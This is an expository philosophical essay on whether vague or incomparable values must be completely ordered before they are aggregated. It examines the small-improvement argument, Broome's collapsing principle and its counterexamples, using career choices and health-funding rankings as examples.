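# Vague and Incomparable Values: Must They Be Put in a Complete Order Before They Are Combined?

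## Orderings, hard cases and what it means to combine values

Philosophers and economists study how careers, medical treatments, works of art and whole states of the world compare in value. Many of these comparisons are easy, but some are hard even for careful people who know all the relevant facts. For example, a student might be choosing between a career in medicine and one in philosophy. Medicine offers her more security and philosophy more intellectual interest, and after long thought she cannot say that either career is better. She doesn't think they are equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in medicine should settle the matter, but for her it would not.

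The student's private difficulty becomes a structural problem for anyone who has to combine several values into one ranking. A health authority that funds treatments, for example, has to weigh longer lives against better ones, and it can't make a complete list of treatments from best to worst if nobody can rank some pairs. It can force those pairs into an order or work with a ranking that has gaps. Whether it must close the gaps before combining the values depends on what makes the student's case hard, and philosophers disagree about that.

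### Rankings and scores

The relation "at least as good as" is enough to define the three conventional comparisons, "better than", "worse than" and "equally good". Option A is better than option B, and B is worse than A, if A is at least as good as B but B is not at least as good as A. They are equally good if each is at least as good as the other.

The relation is transitive if it carries over from one comparison to the next: when x is at least as good as y, which in turn is at least as good as z, then x is also at least as good as z. It is complete if, in every pair of options, one or both are at least as good as the other. A complete ordering meets both conditions, so exactly one of the conventional comparisons holds between any two options. A partial ordering is transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. Raleigh notes in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that,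 in strict mathematical usage, a partial order also rules out ties between distinct items. The looser sense suits values better, since two different lunches may well be equally good.

Partial orderings arise as soon as more than one thing matters. Suppose the student ranks one career above another exactly when it is at least as good on both security and intellectual interest, and better on at least one. Her ranking is transitive and puts a secure, absorbing job above a precarious, dull one, but it does not rank medicine and philosophy against each other.

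Aggregation combines several rankings or scores into one overall ranking. These may represent different values, as when the student weighs security against interest in her own life, or different people, as when an authority combines a policy's effects on each of a million citizens. Gaps in a ranking can arise at either level, so what is good for one person may already be hard to rank before anyone combines it with what is good for the rest.

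The most familiar way to combine values is a weighted sum. In an invented example, medicine scores 8 for security and 5 for interest, and philosophy scores 4 and 9. If the weight on security is *w* and the weight on interest is 1 − *w*, medicine's total is 8*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 3*w* and philosophy's is 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*. Medicine has the higher total when *w* is above one half, philosophy does when *w* is below one half, and they tie at 6.5 when *w* is exactly one half.

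The student gets a verdict whatever weight she settles on, because of a property of numbers rather than anything she has discovered about careers. For any two real numbers, exactly one of "less than", "equal to" and "greater than" holds. This is the law of trichotomy, from which the philosophers' "trichotomy" of value relations takes its name (Constantinescu 2011, *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*). So if every option has one number, and a higher number means a higher rank, the ranking is complete wherever the numbers came from, and it is transitive because "greater than" is. Reward models, the learned functions that score an AI system's outputs during training, order every pair of outputs for the same reason. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, conclude that if the conventional comparisons do not cover every pair, single real numbers cannot represent values accurately.

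But a complete ordering does not require a unit of value. Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, points out that a lifetime achievement plainly contributes more to a person's well-being than an apple pie does, even though there may be no unit for measuring both contributions. The lack of a unit therefore cannot be what makes medicine and philosophy hard to rank. Much of the literature obscures this by using "incommensurable" in different senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some writers apply the word to options that we can rank but not measure on a common scale, some to options that we cannot even rank, and others to comparison problems of any kind.

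### The small-improvement test

The student's reason for denying that her two careers are equally good resembles a test that Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, used in 1954 to tell preference from indifference. A person who is indifferent between two options should take whichever one comes with a bonus. In 1974 the philosopher Ronald de Sousa used the idea to argue against the assumption that preferences are complete. He imagined a woman who had no preference between her virtue and $1,000, and still had none when the sum rose to $1,500. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, applied the test to values in 1986, using the example of a person who could become a lawyer or a clarinettist. Chang later gave the argument its usual name.

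In the argument below, M is the medical career, P is the philosophical one, and M+ is the medical career with slightly better pay.

1. M is not better than P, and P is not better than M.
2. M+ is better than M.
3. M+ is not better than P.
4. Suppose that M and P are equally good.
5. Then M+ is better than P, because equals can stand in for each other in comparisons (from 2 and 4).
6. But step 5 contradicts step 3, so M and P are not equally good.
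7. Hence none of the conventional comparisons holds between M and P (from 1 and 6).

If step 7 is true, the ordering of careers is incomplete. Apparent examples of incompleteness are easy to find wherever options differ along several dimensions. Andersson and Herlitz compare a week in Iceland with a week in Seoul, and doubt that a better meal on the flight to Reykjavik would make Iceland the better trip. They expect the same problem in any ethical theory that counts both the length and quality of people's lives.

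The reasoning from step 4 onwards is valid, given transitivity, but step 3 is stronger than the student's report supports. She can report only that she does not *judge* the better-paid medical career to be better than philosophy, while step 3 is the claim that it *is not* better. If her report replaces step 3, the contradiction disappears, because M+ may well be better than P without her seeing it. Step 1 also treats her not judging that a relation holds as showing that it does not hold.

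Transitivity can also be challenged. Raleigh shows that the argument can be reversed. Somebody who is sure of completeness can accept steps 1 to 3, infer that M and P must be equally good because no other comparison is left, and conclude that transitivity fails. The hard-case judgments, transitivity and completeness are jointly inconsistent, and the test does not show which to drop. The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, in which a trader with cyclical preferences pays for each swap and ends up poorer, with only what she started with. This defence does not help here because, as Raleigh observes, such arguments assume completeness. There is also some experimental evidence against transitivity from Messerli and Reuter, who put hard cases to ordinary people. On Raleigh's reading of their results, a significant majority would violate transitivity.

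Those answers concern how people judge, and only indirectly how values are related. Raleigh leans weakly towards keeping transitivity, and he quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. Anyone who wants to combine values also has a practical reason to keep transitivity, though not a proof that it holds, because without it there is not even a partial ordering to work with.

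### Three readings of a hard case

Suppose we keep transitivity. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) sorts philosophers by their view of pairs such as medicine and philosophy. Some think that one of the conventional comparisons holds but that we do not know which. Others think it is indeterminate which one holds. A third group thinks that none of them holds.

On the simplest version of the ignorance reading, one career is better or the two are exactly equal, but the student lacks the information or skill to tell which. Donald Regan defended this view in reply to Raz. He held that a fully rational person would never assert steps 1, 2 and 3 together, and would say only that she was uncertain.

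*Hard Choices* replies with cases in which the chooser is the authority. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. You add whipped cream to the pie, which improves it, and still neither tastes better. You aren't missing any fact about the desserts, because the question is how they taste to you now. Chang makes the same point about a choice between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. Where the chooser lacks this authority, she argues that practical certainty is enough. You can be sure you turned off the kitchen light without going back to check, and you can be sure in the same way that neither of two careers is better and that they are not equal.

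The dessert case is good evidence that a comparison can be hard even when no information is missing, but it is weaker evidence that a comparison can be hard without ignorance of any kind. If the difficulty lies in the meaning of "tastier", you may know exactly how the pie and the sorbet taste to you and still not know whether the word applies.

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, where it is unclear whether the word applies. A man of two metres is tall and a man of a metre and a half is not, but some men in between are borderline cases of "tall". Measuring them more accurately doesn't help, because we may already know their heights to the millimetre.

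A sharpening of a vague word is one admissible way of making it precise. For "tall", we might draw the line at 178, 180 or 182 centimetres. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, the moral philosopher John Broome defines a statement as definitely true if and only if it is true on every sharpening. A man two metres tall is definitely tall. A man of 181 centimetres is tall if the line falls at 178 or 180 but not if it falls at 182, so he is neither definitely tall nor definitely not tall. Yet he is definitely either tall or not tall, because every sharpening puts him on one side of its line.

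A hard case can then be defined exactly as a pair of options for which none of the conventional comparisons definitely holds. If the student merely lacks some information about the two professions, her choice only looks like a hard case.

Philosophers disagree about why it is unclear whether the man of 181 centimetres is tall. Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, believe that "tall" has a sharp cut-off and that nobody can know where it is. On their view, vagueness is this kind of ignorance, and "definitely" marks the cases in which we are free of it. Some of them argue that if hard cases are borderline cases of "better than", and if vagueness is ignorance, then the small-improvement test does not show that the ordering of values is incomplete.

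Suppose that medicine is in fact very slightly worse than philosophy, and that its salary gradually rises. At some exact salary the two careers become equally good, and the next rise makes medicine better, but nobody can tell when this happens. Steps 1, 2 and 3 are then never true together, because if neither career is better, they are exactly equal, and any improvement to medicine makes it better. Those who infer a gap in the ordering conclude that there is no ranking when they just don't know what it is.

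The two assumptions do not quite entail this, as Broome pointed out in the 1990s. An epistemicist could also believe in a range of salaries, with sharp but unknowable ends, at which medicine is neither better than philosophy, nor worse, nor equally good. Defenders of the conditional argument give two replies. First, if the two careers are equally good at one salary in the range, then medicine is better at every higher salary and worse at every lower one, so no gap remains. If there is no such salary, then we know that the careers are never equally good, yet in a hard case that question seems as open as whether one is better. Second, if "good career" has a sharp boundary, then two careers on opposite sides of it can be ranked even if they had looked unrankable, because the good one is surely better than the one that is not good. This second reply fails on some unusual theories of value, which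 allow a good thing not to be better than one that is neither good, bad nor neutral.

How persuasive the dilemma is depends on whether it still seems possible that the two careers are equal. Raz and Chang would say it does not, because they think the small improvement has shown that the careers are not equal. The argument also depends on two assumptions that its defenders take as given, and they allow that some goods may be incomparable for reasons unrelated to vagueness. Their conclusion would be of limited use to a health authority, which could not set funding by an ordering that nobody can know. But the authority would have grounds to use probabilities for its unranked pairs, as it does when it is unsure whether a drug works.

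Many philosophers find it incredible that "tall" has a hidden cut-off. They think our use of the word doesn't settle whether the man of 181 centimetres is tall, so the claim that he is tall is neither true nor false. Broome takes the same view of comparatives. In an early example, quoted in Piggins and Salles (2007), he compares Stonehenge with several churches. He ranks St Peter's as more impressive than Stonehenge, and Stonehenge as more impressive than the gospel chapel in Stoke Pewsey. He then considers whether Salisbury Cathedral is more impressive than Stonehenge and writes, "I think there is no determinate answer to this question."

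The weighted sum gives a simple model of this. Let each weight *w* on security between 0.45 and 0.55 be one sharpening of "better career". Medicine is better at some of these weights, philosophy is better at others, and they are equal at 0.5, so none of the conventional comparisons definitely holds. If medicine's security score rises from 8 to 8.1, the improved medical career is better than the original at every weight, and so definitely better. But it beats philosophy only when *w* is above roughly 0.494, so it is still not definitely better than philosophy. The two careers therefore satisfy the small-improvement test, even though every sharpening is a complete ordering.

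In this model, the argument's conclusion depends on how we read the "not" in step 3. M+ is *not definitely* better than P, and if we read step 1 in the same way, the argument shows that no conventional comparison definitely holds, so the pair is a hard case. To conclude that the ordering has a real gap, we need the stronger claim that M+ is *definitely not* better than P. That claim is false, because M+ is better on the higher weights.

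It is hard to say whether an ordering of this kind is complete. On every sharpening, medicine is better than philosophy, worse, or equally good, so it is definitely true that one of the three comparisons holds. But none of them is definitely true. Critics of this treatment of vagueness find it hard to accept that an "or" statement can be true when none of its parts is. Its supporters answer that we already accept this when we say that a borderline man is either tall or not tall.

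Raz made a stronger claim about hard cases. On his account, as Constantinescu sets it out, it is plainly false that one option is better than the other, that it is worse, or that the two are equally good. Raz knew of the indeterminacy reading but thought it less significant, a product of "the vagueness and absence of sharp boundaries which infect language generally". Two options are incomparable in Raz's sense if definitely none of the three conventional comparisons holds between them. Broome calls this hard incommensurateness, and he calls the indeterminate kind soft. Chang agrees with Raz that the conventional comparisons fail, but she thinks some of these pairs are still comparable by a fourth relation, which she calls parity.

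If the two careers are incomparable, steps 1 and 3 are true as they stand, and careers are only partially ordered. No choice of weights would then count as a sharpening of "better", since any choice would rank a pair that has no ranking. A health authority that gave single scores to incomparable treatments would be wrong about every such pair, whatever weights it chose. If the comparison is merely indeterminate, the same scores would be one of several admissible ways to make "better" precise.

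The student's reaction to the pay rise does not help us choose between these two accounts, because she would react the same way whichever was true. Broome therefore first tried to decide between them using a principle that he thought governed every comparative, including "redder than" and "better than".

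## Broome's collapsing argument, premise by premise

*Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?* (Gustafsson 2018) adopts Broome's definition of a comparative as a relation that we form from a predicate by adding "more" or "-er". "Redder than" comes from "red" and, irregularly, "better than" comes from "good". In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, Broome (1997) argued that no comparative can have incomparable pairs and also be vague. Since "better than" is vague, he concluded that no two options are incomparable. The first premise needs the most defence, because it seems at first that a ranking could have gaps with vague boundaries.

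### One item fixed, the other moving

To study a hard comparison, Broome fixes one item and moves the other along a scale. In his colour example, he compares a fixed reddish orange, A, with a smooth range of colours that runs from pure red at the top to bluish purple at the bottom. Colours near the top are definitely redder than A, and A is definitely redder than colours near the bottom. We cannot say whether some purples in the middle are redder than A. Colour is a good place to start because "redder than" presumably does not combine several factors, so the difficulty can't come from weighing one factor against another.

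Broome called this arrangement a standard configuration, and he built others from practical choices. Suppose a government must either preserve a rainforest or open it to commercial exploitation. We hold preservation fixed and imagine larger and larger economic benefits from exploitation. Preservation is better if the benefits are minute, and Broome supposes that exploitation is better if they are enormous. For the student choosing a career, we can hold the philosophy job fixed and let the pay in medicine rise from almost nothing to a fortune. The jobs in between don't have to exist, as long as we can imagine them.

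The scale has to be long enough at both ends. *Instances of Indeterminacy* (Piggins and Salles 2007) illustrates this with two candidates for a post. One candidate's teaching and research stay fixed while the other's teaching improves, and the scale must run from versions of the second candidate who are worse than the first to versions who are better. Some pairs may fail this condition. Broome imagines comparing a chain of churches with Georg Cantor's proof that nobody can list all the real numbers. Perhaps no church, however grand or dull, is determinately more or less impressive than the proof, though he leaves the question open. His argument would not apply to such a pair, because it relies on the edges of the hard zone and this zone would have none.

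### Two borderlines and three layouts

At each salary the student can ask whether medicine is better than philosophy, and whether philosophy is better than medicine. The answers cannot both be yes, but each question may have its own range of borderline salaries. Broome distinguishes three ways the two ranges could lie relative to each other. The table illustrates them with invented medical salaries, in thousands of dollars.

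| Layout | Borderline whether philosophy is better | Borderline whether medicine is better | Salaries at which definitely neither is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 60 to 100 | 60 to 100 | none |
| Overlapping | 60 to 85 | 75 to 100 | none |
| Separate | 60 to 70 | 90 to 100 | 70 to 90 |

In all three layouts, philosophy is definitely better when medicine pays less than 60, and medicine is definitely better when it pays more than 100. Only the separate layout contains incomparable careers. In that layout, definitely neither career is better when medicine pays between 70 and 90. The small-improvement test shows that they are not equally good either. If they were equal at a salary of 80, medicine would be better at 81, but 81 is also between 70 and 90.

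The weighted sum produces the matching layout because, at any fixed weight on security, medicine goes from worse than philosophy to better at a single level of pay. The answers to both questions therefore change at that level, and when the weight varies, the two borderline ranges move together.

### The collapsing principle

At a salary of 95 in the overlapping or the separate layout, philosophy is definitely not better than medicine, but it is borderline whether medicine is better than philosophy. Medicine has the higher standing but isn't definitely better. Broome found this odd enough to propose a principle that excludes it.

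Broome stated the principle in 1997 in terms of truth and falsity. For any comparative "Fer than" and any two things x and y, if "y is Fer than x" is false and "x is Fer than y" is not false, then "x is Fer than y" is true. Under this principle, a comparison that looked borderline, neither true nor false, collapses into a definite one whenever its reverse is false.

Broome also gave a more general version, for readers who believe that truth comes in degrees or who hold some other theory of vagueness. If "x is Fer than y" is more true than "y is Fer than x", then "x is Fer than y" is simply true. He uses "more true" broadly, so that a true statement is more true than one that is neither true nor false, which is more true than a false one. The principle covers only pairs of statements that make the same comparison in opposite directions. Broome does not extend it to every statement and its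 negation because, as he remarks, someone who is more dead than alive is not necessarily dead.

The general version causes trouble if we measure degrees of truth with numbers, because almost every hard case would then disappear. In the weighted-sum model, the slightly improved medical career beats philosophy on about 56 per cent of the range of admissible weights. If this percentage measured how true it is that medicine is better, the general version would make medicine definitely better, even though philosophy comes out ahead on the other 44 per cent.

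Broome replies, following the philosopher Adam Morton, that degrees of truth cannot all be ranked in a single order, as numbers can. If x is redder than y, then "x is red" is truer than "y is red". But for some pairs it is indeterminate which is redder, and then it must also be indeterminate which statement is truer. So there can be a range of salaries at which neither "medicine is better" nor "philosophy is better" is truer than the other. As the salary rises through that range, "medicine is better" can still become truer and "philosophy is better" less true.

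By 2022 Broome had accepted that the principle is not true of every comparative, and that year he restated it with the word "definitely". If X is definitely not Fer than Y, and "Y is Fer than X" is not definitely false, then Y is definitely Fer than X. In terms of sharpenings, if X ranks ahead on none and Y ranks ahead on at least one, then Y ranks ahead on all of them. This is a strong claim, because we might have expected the two to be equal, or not ranked at all, on the remaining sharpenings.

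Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, shows that the collapsing principle is equivalent to a condition he calls the symmetry of indeterminacy: whenever "x is Fer than y" is indeterminate, so is "y is Fer than x". To derive this condition from the principle, suppose the first comparison is indeterminate. If y were definitely Fer than x, then x would definitely not be Fer than y. If y were definitely not Fer than x, the principle would make x definitely Fer than y. Either way, the first comparison would be determinate, contrary to our supposition, so the second must be indeterminate too.

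Rabinowicz credits the proof in the other direction to Erik Carlson. Suppose "y is Fer than x" is false and the reverse comparison is not. If it were indeterminate whether x is Fer than y, then by symmetry it would also be indeterminate whether y is Fer than x, which contradicts the first assumption. So it must be true that x is Fer than y. Only the matching layout in the table satisfies the condition, because the other two include salaries at which one question is borderline and the other is not.

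### Broome's reasons for the principle

Broome gives what he calls his "only real argument" for the principle. If "y is Fer than x" is false and "x is Fer than y" is not false, then x is clearly ahead of y in how F it is, and the slightest advantage is enough to make x Fer than y. For example, one object is heavier than another if the scales tip towards it ever so slightly.

Broome supports this with a thought experiment in which each new suburb of Canberra must be named after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one. You are choosing between Exe and Wye, and you conclude that "Wye is the greater" is false but that "Exe is the greater" is not false. If neither were the greater, you might toss a coin, whether or not they were equally great. But Broome thinks that you need not hesitate here, and that it would be quite wrong to give the suburb to Wye. Since the prize is for being the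 greater Australian, he argues, it could not be so obvious that Exe should win unless Exe was the greater. Whether there is a prize does not affect which of them is greater.

Both considerations are weaker than they look. When scales tip, one object has more weight than the other, and "heavier than" is about weight. The asymmetry between Exe and Wye is in the status of two statements, and a further step is needed to conclude that the two differ in greatness. You might also have a good reason to give the suburb to Exe even if he isn't definitely greater. No sharpening of "greater" makes it a mistake to give it to Exe, but at least one makes it a mistake to give it to Wye. The decision may be obvious only because Exe is the safe choice. The principle is still attractive, but Broome supports it mostly by asking us to share his sense that it is obvious.

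### Why a vague edge leaves no room for a gap

Elson rejects the collapsing principle in *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle*, but he clearly explains how Broome uses it. He holds a job in philosophy fixed and varies the salary of a job in banking. The philosophy job is clearly better if the banking job pays $10,000 a year, and the banking job is clearly better if it pays $1 million. Suppose the two jobs are incomparable in some zone between these salaries, and the zone has no sharp upper edge. Say, for example, that $150,000 lies well inside the zone and $200,000 lies on its blurred edge.

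1. The philosophy job and the $150,000 banking job are incomparable, so definitely neither is better.
2. It is a borderline matter whether the $200,000 banking job is better than the philosophy job.
3. The $200,000 banking job is definitely better than the $150,000 one.
4. The philosophy job is definitely not better than the $200,000 banking job. If it were better on some sharpening, then on that sharpening it would also be better than the $150,000 job (from 3, by transitivity), which step 1 excludes.
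5. By the collapsing principle, the $200,000 banking job is definitely better than the philosophy job (from 2 and 4).
6. But step 5 contradicts step 2.

Elson treats step 4 as following directly from the description of the case, since a job on the upper edge of the zone is either incomparable with the philosophy job or better than it. The longer reasoning from transitivity comes from Rabinowicz, who gave it for an example in population ethics. A parallel argument works at the lower edge, with the philosophy job as the better one.

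Few people would want to give up step 3 or the transitivity of "better than". Anyone who keeps both and accepts the principle must deny either that the jobs are incomparable or that the edge is vague. The principle alone still allows a zone of incomparable jobs if its edges are sharp, so that at some exact salary the banking job is incomparable with the philosophy job, and one more cent makes the banking job definitely better.

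Relations with this structure are easy to invent. Broome defines one object as "mucheavier" than another if it is more than a kilogram heavier. Compared with a 10-kilogram object, anything from 9 to 11 kilograms is neither mucheavier nor less mucheavy, and both edges of that range are exact. He doubts that this is really a comparative, because objects have no property of being mucheavy apart from their weight. He regards the relation as a fragment of "heavier than" and suspects that any comparative with gaps would turn out to be a fragment of a complete one, although he does not claim to have proved it.

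### The premise that "better than" is vague

To exclude incomparable options, Broome therefore has to show that "better than" is vague where it matters, in comparisons between very different things. We can't infer this from the vagueness of "good". Constantinescu (2016), in *Vague Comparisons*, points out that "tall" is vague but "taller than" is not. The comparison can seem vague when a man is taller than his neighbour only if we count a mole on the top of his head, because it is vague whether his name refers to the body with the mole or the body without it. Once we decide that, the comparison is no longer vague.

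"Balder than" is different. Constantinescu compares Gandhi in the late 1920s, who had short, thin hair spread fairly evenly over his head, with Churchill, who had thicker hair and bare patches. An imagined series of photographs begins with Churchill in about 1900, when he had a full head of hair, and adds a new photograph after he loses each hair, until none is left. We compare each photograph with a single picture of Gandhi. At the start Gandhi is definitely balder, and at the end Churchill is, but it is hard to believe that the loss of any one hair reverses or cancels the comparison. This is Broome's device applied to a smooth scale. Constantinescu thinks that many other comparatives work like this, including those of "kind", "just" and "beautiful". "Better than" seems to belong with them, at least when an option can be good in several ways.

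Broome admits that such comparatives are less obviously vague than "red". If the fixed colour exactly matches some colour in the range, then everything above the match is redder and everything below it is less red, so the change is sharp. But when the fixed colour matches nothing in the range, he cannot find a sharp change and knows of nobody who can. He does not believe that redness could have a boundary that no one can detect, and he thinks the same is true of value.

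Someone could still insist that "better than" is sharp and has gaps. She might accept what economists call the Pareto criterion, that one social arrangement is better than another if and only if it is better for at least one person and worse for nobody. If it is always clear what is better for each person, her ranking of arrangements is exact, and it leaves out every pair in which one person gains and another loses. Broome replies with an example in which a piece of good fortune could go to either of two people, neither of whom has a special claim to it. One already has everything she could want and would hardly benefit, while the other would escape from grinding poverty. He argues that anyone who thinks outcomes can be better or worse at all must agree that it is better for the second person to have it, so we can sometimes weigh one person's good against another's. Once we admit that, it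 will sometimes be unclear how much each person's good should count.

This reply seems right, and the premise is probably the safest part of the argument. Even Elson, who thinks the collapsing principle is false or empty, agrees that a zone with no vagueness at its edge is implausible.

But Broome's objection to the rival view's hidden boundaries also counts against his own view. In the matching layout, medicine is definitely better at every salary above 100. Just below 100, we would expect "medicine is better" to be nearly true and "philosophy is better" to be nearly false. The first would then be truer than the second, so the general version of the principle would make medicine definitely better there too. To prevent this, Broome has to say that "medicine is better" drops at once from true to some degree that is not even nearly true. He concedes that this is paradoxical, but accepts it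 as "the lesser of two evils". He can fairly reply that a fall from true to not true is less abrupt than the fall from true to false at the edge of a sharp zone of incomparability, but his view still has a boundary that nobody can detect.

### What follows if the argument succeeds

If the collapsing principle holds for "better than", and "better than" is vague at the edges of every hard zone, then every hard case that fits the device is an indeterminate comparison. Herlitz and Andersson (2018) describe the argument as directed against all "non-conventional comparative relations", including parity, imprecise equality and the incomparability that Raz described. Chang's claim that items on a par are still comparable does not protect parity, because the derivation uses only her other claim, that it is definite that neither item is better.

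If Broome's conclusion is right, the usual description of the student's choice is misleading. People usually say that neither career is better and that they are not equally good, and Broome used the same formula in an earlier book. This suggests that it is false that medicine is better, when on his view it is neither true nor false. Some writers still call values incomparable when their comparison is vague. Constantinescu, for example, uses "soft incomparabilism" for the view that values are incomparable only in this sense.

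The student cannot use any of this to choose a career. The principle settles a comparison only when one option is definitely ruled out as better and the other is not. That never happens in the matching layout, because whenever it is borderline whether one option is better, it is also borderline whether the other is. A health authority likewise cannot use the principle to work out how to score two treatments that it cannot rank, or to establish that one of them is better.

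The argument may not even establish that one of the conventional comparisons definitely holds. Rabinowicz points out that vagueness excludes, at most, *determinate* incomparability. It could still be indeterminate whether careers in medicine and philosophy are incomparable, because they might be incomparable on some sharpenings of "better" while medicine is better on others and philosophy on yet others. Such a pair satisfies the collapsing principle, since neither career is definitely not better than the other.

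Broome can show that not every sharpening has a gap of this kind. If every one did, then at some salaries near the top of the hard zone, medicine would be better on some sharpenings and philosophy on none. The principle would then make medicine definitely better at those salaries, so they would not be in the hard zone. His argument against gaps in the remaining sharpenings is much less secure than this derivation. He can only say that he has found no clear case of a comparative with gaps, even among artificial ones, and that it is therefore reasonable to doubt that any sharpening has them. If none does, each sharpening is a complete ordering, and it is definitely true that medicine is better, worse or equally good.

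The argument also depends on vagueness being something other than ignorance. If "better than" has a sharp boundary that we cannot know, every comparison is either true or false, and "not false" means "true". The 1997 principle then reduces to "if x is better than y, x is better than y", so Elson calls it empty or trivial on that view. The later wording is not trivial if "definitely" means "knowably", but it is then a claim about what we can know, and the tipping scales give no reason to believe it. Someone who thinks vagueness is ignorance can therefore accept Broome's original principle and still believe that some careers are incomparable.

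## Counterexamples to the collapsing principle and what survives them

Broome claimed that the collapsing principle holds for every comparative, so a single comparative that violates it refutes it in that form. A counterexample needs two items, x and y, such that x is definitely not ahead of y but it is borderline whether y is ahead of x. Broome's critics have produced several, and he now accepts that at least one works. How much of his case survives depends on whether careers and medical treatments resemble the examples in which the principle fails.

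Chang had a different worry, about what the principle would show even if it were true. Suppose you judge that "Wye is the greater Australian" is false and that "Exe is the greater" is neither true nor false. The principle implies that these judgments cannot both be right. You could conclude, as Broome wants, that Exe is the greater. But you could equally keep the judgment that this isn't true, and conclude that it is false. Constantinescu replies that Broome needs only the contradiction, because it already rules out a gap with a vague edge. He admits that the principle loses much of its appeal if it doesn't favour Exe, and he relies on the general version, stated in terms of "more true", to support the conclusion that Exe is the greater. If the principle is true, his reply protects the logic of the argument.

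### Properties that may or may not count

Erik Carlson published two counterexamples in 2004. In one, which Constantinescu quotes, Alf and Beth are equally good in every respect that definitely bears on how good a philosopher is, but Alf has more rhetorical skill. Our idea of a good philosopher may not settle whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better one, though it certainly doesn't make anyone a worse one. So Beth is definitely not the better philosopher, and it is a borderline matter whether Alf is. But the collapsing principle implies that Alf is definitely better. Carlson's other example compares two alarm clocks that differ only in that one is waterproof. It is unclear whether being waterproof makes an alarm clock better if it will probably never get wet.

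Broome answered in 2009 that the collapsing principle excludes properties whose relevance is indeterminate. In a passage that Elson quotes, Broome wrote that he saw "no reason to think there can be that sort of indefiniteness in the facts". He added that Carlson's example assumes such indefiniteness without demonstrating it.

This is circular as a defence of the principle. Every general claim excludes its own counterexamples, so if that were a sufficient answer, no case could refute a general claim. Broome has a better objection when he asks why we should believe that relevance can be indeterminate, but ordinary examples give plenty of support for it. In *Vague Comparisons*, Constantinescu asks whether going to mass is part of being religious and whether chastity is a virtue. People who use the words "religious" and "virtuous" competently may find no definite answer.

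Broome's own account of hard cases makes his answer harder to defend. He thinks that the weight a consideration should have is often indeterminate. In the weighted sum for the student's careers, the admissible weights on security ran from 0.45 to 0.55. If the admissible weights on rhetorical skill run from zero to 0.1, the result is Carlson's example, in which Alf and Beth tie when the weight is zero and Alf is ahead at every other weight. Someone who accepts that weights are often indeterminate needs a reason to think that their range can never begin at zero, and Broome doesn't give one.

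Constantinescu accepts Carlson's examples and narrows the principle to avoid them, applying it only to predicates with determinate criteria, which he calls "intensionally determinate". In the hard comparisons that interest Broome, we know which considerations count but not how to rank them against each other, whereas with Alf and Beth we don't know which considerations count. Constantinescu regards this as an indeterminacy in "good philosopher" that "better philosopher" inherits. He argues that the restriction is not ad hoc, since Broome meant the principle for comparisons.

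In a later example of his, a hundred people match a woman called Eee in every undisputed virtue. Their scores for chastity run from 1 to 100, and Eee is less chaste than any of them. If it is unclear whether chastity is a virtue, then for each of the hundred it is unclear whether that person is more virtuous than Eee. This series has no clear cases at either end, whereas the series Broome constructs by moving one item along a scale always has clear cases at both ends.

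Carlson had expected this kind of restriction and complained that it would make Broome's argument much less interesting, because properties of doubtful relevance are so common. For example, it may be unclear whether a profession's prestige makes it a better career. Constantinescu has a good answer, which is that we can fix what counts towards a good career in several ways and run Broome's argument separately on each. If the restricted principle is true, none of them allows a range of incomparable careers with vague boundaries, and doubt about the criteria only adds to the indeterminacy.

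### A preference for large countries

Elson then produced a counterexample in which everything relevant is definitely relevant. He likes to visit large countries on holiday. He cares only whether a country is large, not how large it is, so Russia's greater size gives him no reason to prefer it to the United States. Suppose that China, France and Ireland are equally good destinations in every respect except size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Elson derives a contradiction from this case.

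1. Ireland is definitely not better than France, since it could be better only if it were large and France were not.
2. It is borderline whether France is better than Ireland, because it is borderline whether France is large.
3. By the collapsing principle, France is definitely better than Ireland.
4. France can be better than Ireland only by being large, so France is definitely large.
5. France is definitely not better than China, because China is definitely large.
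6. It is borderline whether China is better than France, because it is borderline whether France is large.
7. By the collapsing principle, China is definitely better than France.
8. China can be better than France only if France is not large, so France is definitely not large.
9. Steps 4 and 8 contradict each other.

This is a bigger problem for Broome than Carlson's examples were, because he could reject Carlson's judgment about Alf and Beth, but he can't accept a contradiction. He also can't use the principle to exclude borderline large countries. Without borderline cases there would be no vagueness, so hard cases couldn't be cases of vagueness, and the principle would have nothing to apply to. Elson concludes that the principle is either false or empty.

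He first gave the argument with an invented relation. One set of men is "settaller" than another if it contains more tall men. He compared three sets: ten tall men, ten tall men plus one borderline case, and eleven tall men. By the same reasoning, the borderline man is both tall and not tall. The argument works for almost any predicate F if we compare a set of one clear F and one borderline F with a set of just one clear F and with a set of two clear Fs.

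Elson does find comparisons that his objection to the principle does not cover. If one navy has ten warships, and another has ten plus three borderline ones, the principle implies that the second has more warships, but not that any particular borderline ship is a warship. He thinks that any non-arbitrary way of restricting the principle to such cases would make it too narrow to tell us much about value.

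### Gustafsson's denial and Broome's reply

Gustafsson thinks that neither of Elson's examples yields a contradiction. He objects on grammatical grounds that "settaller than" is not a comparative in Broome's sense, because there is no predicate "settall" for it to come from. In "contains more tall men", "more" refers to the number of men, not to a degree of anything. Gustafsson rejects an earlier example of Chang's, "much heavier than", for a similar reason. We can say that one thing is somewhat heavier than another, but not that it is "somewhat much heavier".

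At Carlson's suggestion, he considers a version with a genuine comparative. One country has ten million inhabitants. A second has ten million plus a person who lives right on the border, so it is unclear whether she is an inhabitant. A third has ten million and one inhabitants. The principle makes the second country definitely more populous than the first, and the third definitely more populous than the second. Gustafsson replies that this is consistent if populousness comes in finer degrees than whole persons, because the second country could then be more populous than the first without definitely having more inhabitants. He grants that this is hard to believe.

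Gustafsson's reply to the holiday example has the same form. Elson assumes that if one of two otherwise equal countries is better, it is large and the other is not. Gustafsson weakens this assumption by also allowing a large country to be better than a borderline large one, and a borderline large country to be better than one that is not large. Steps 4 and 8 then fail. China is definitely better than France, France is definitely better than Ireland, and France can remain a borderline case of a large country.

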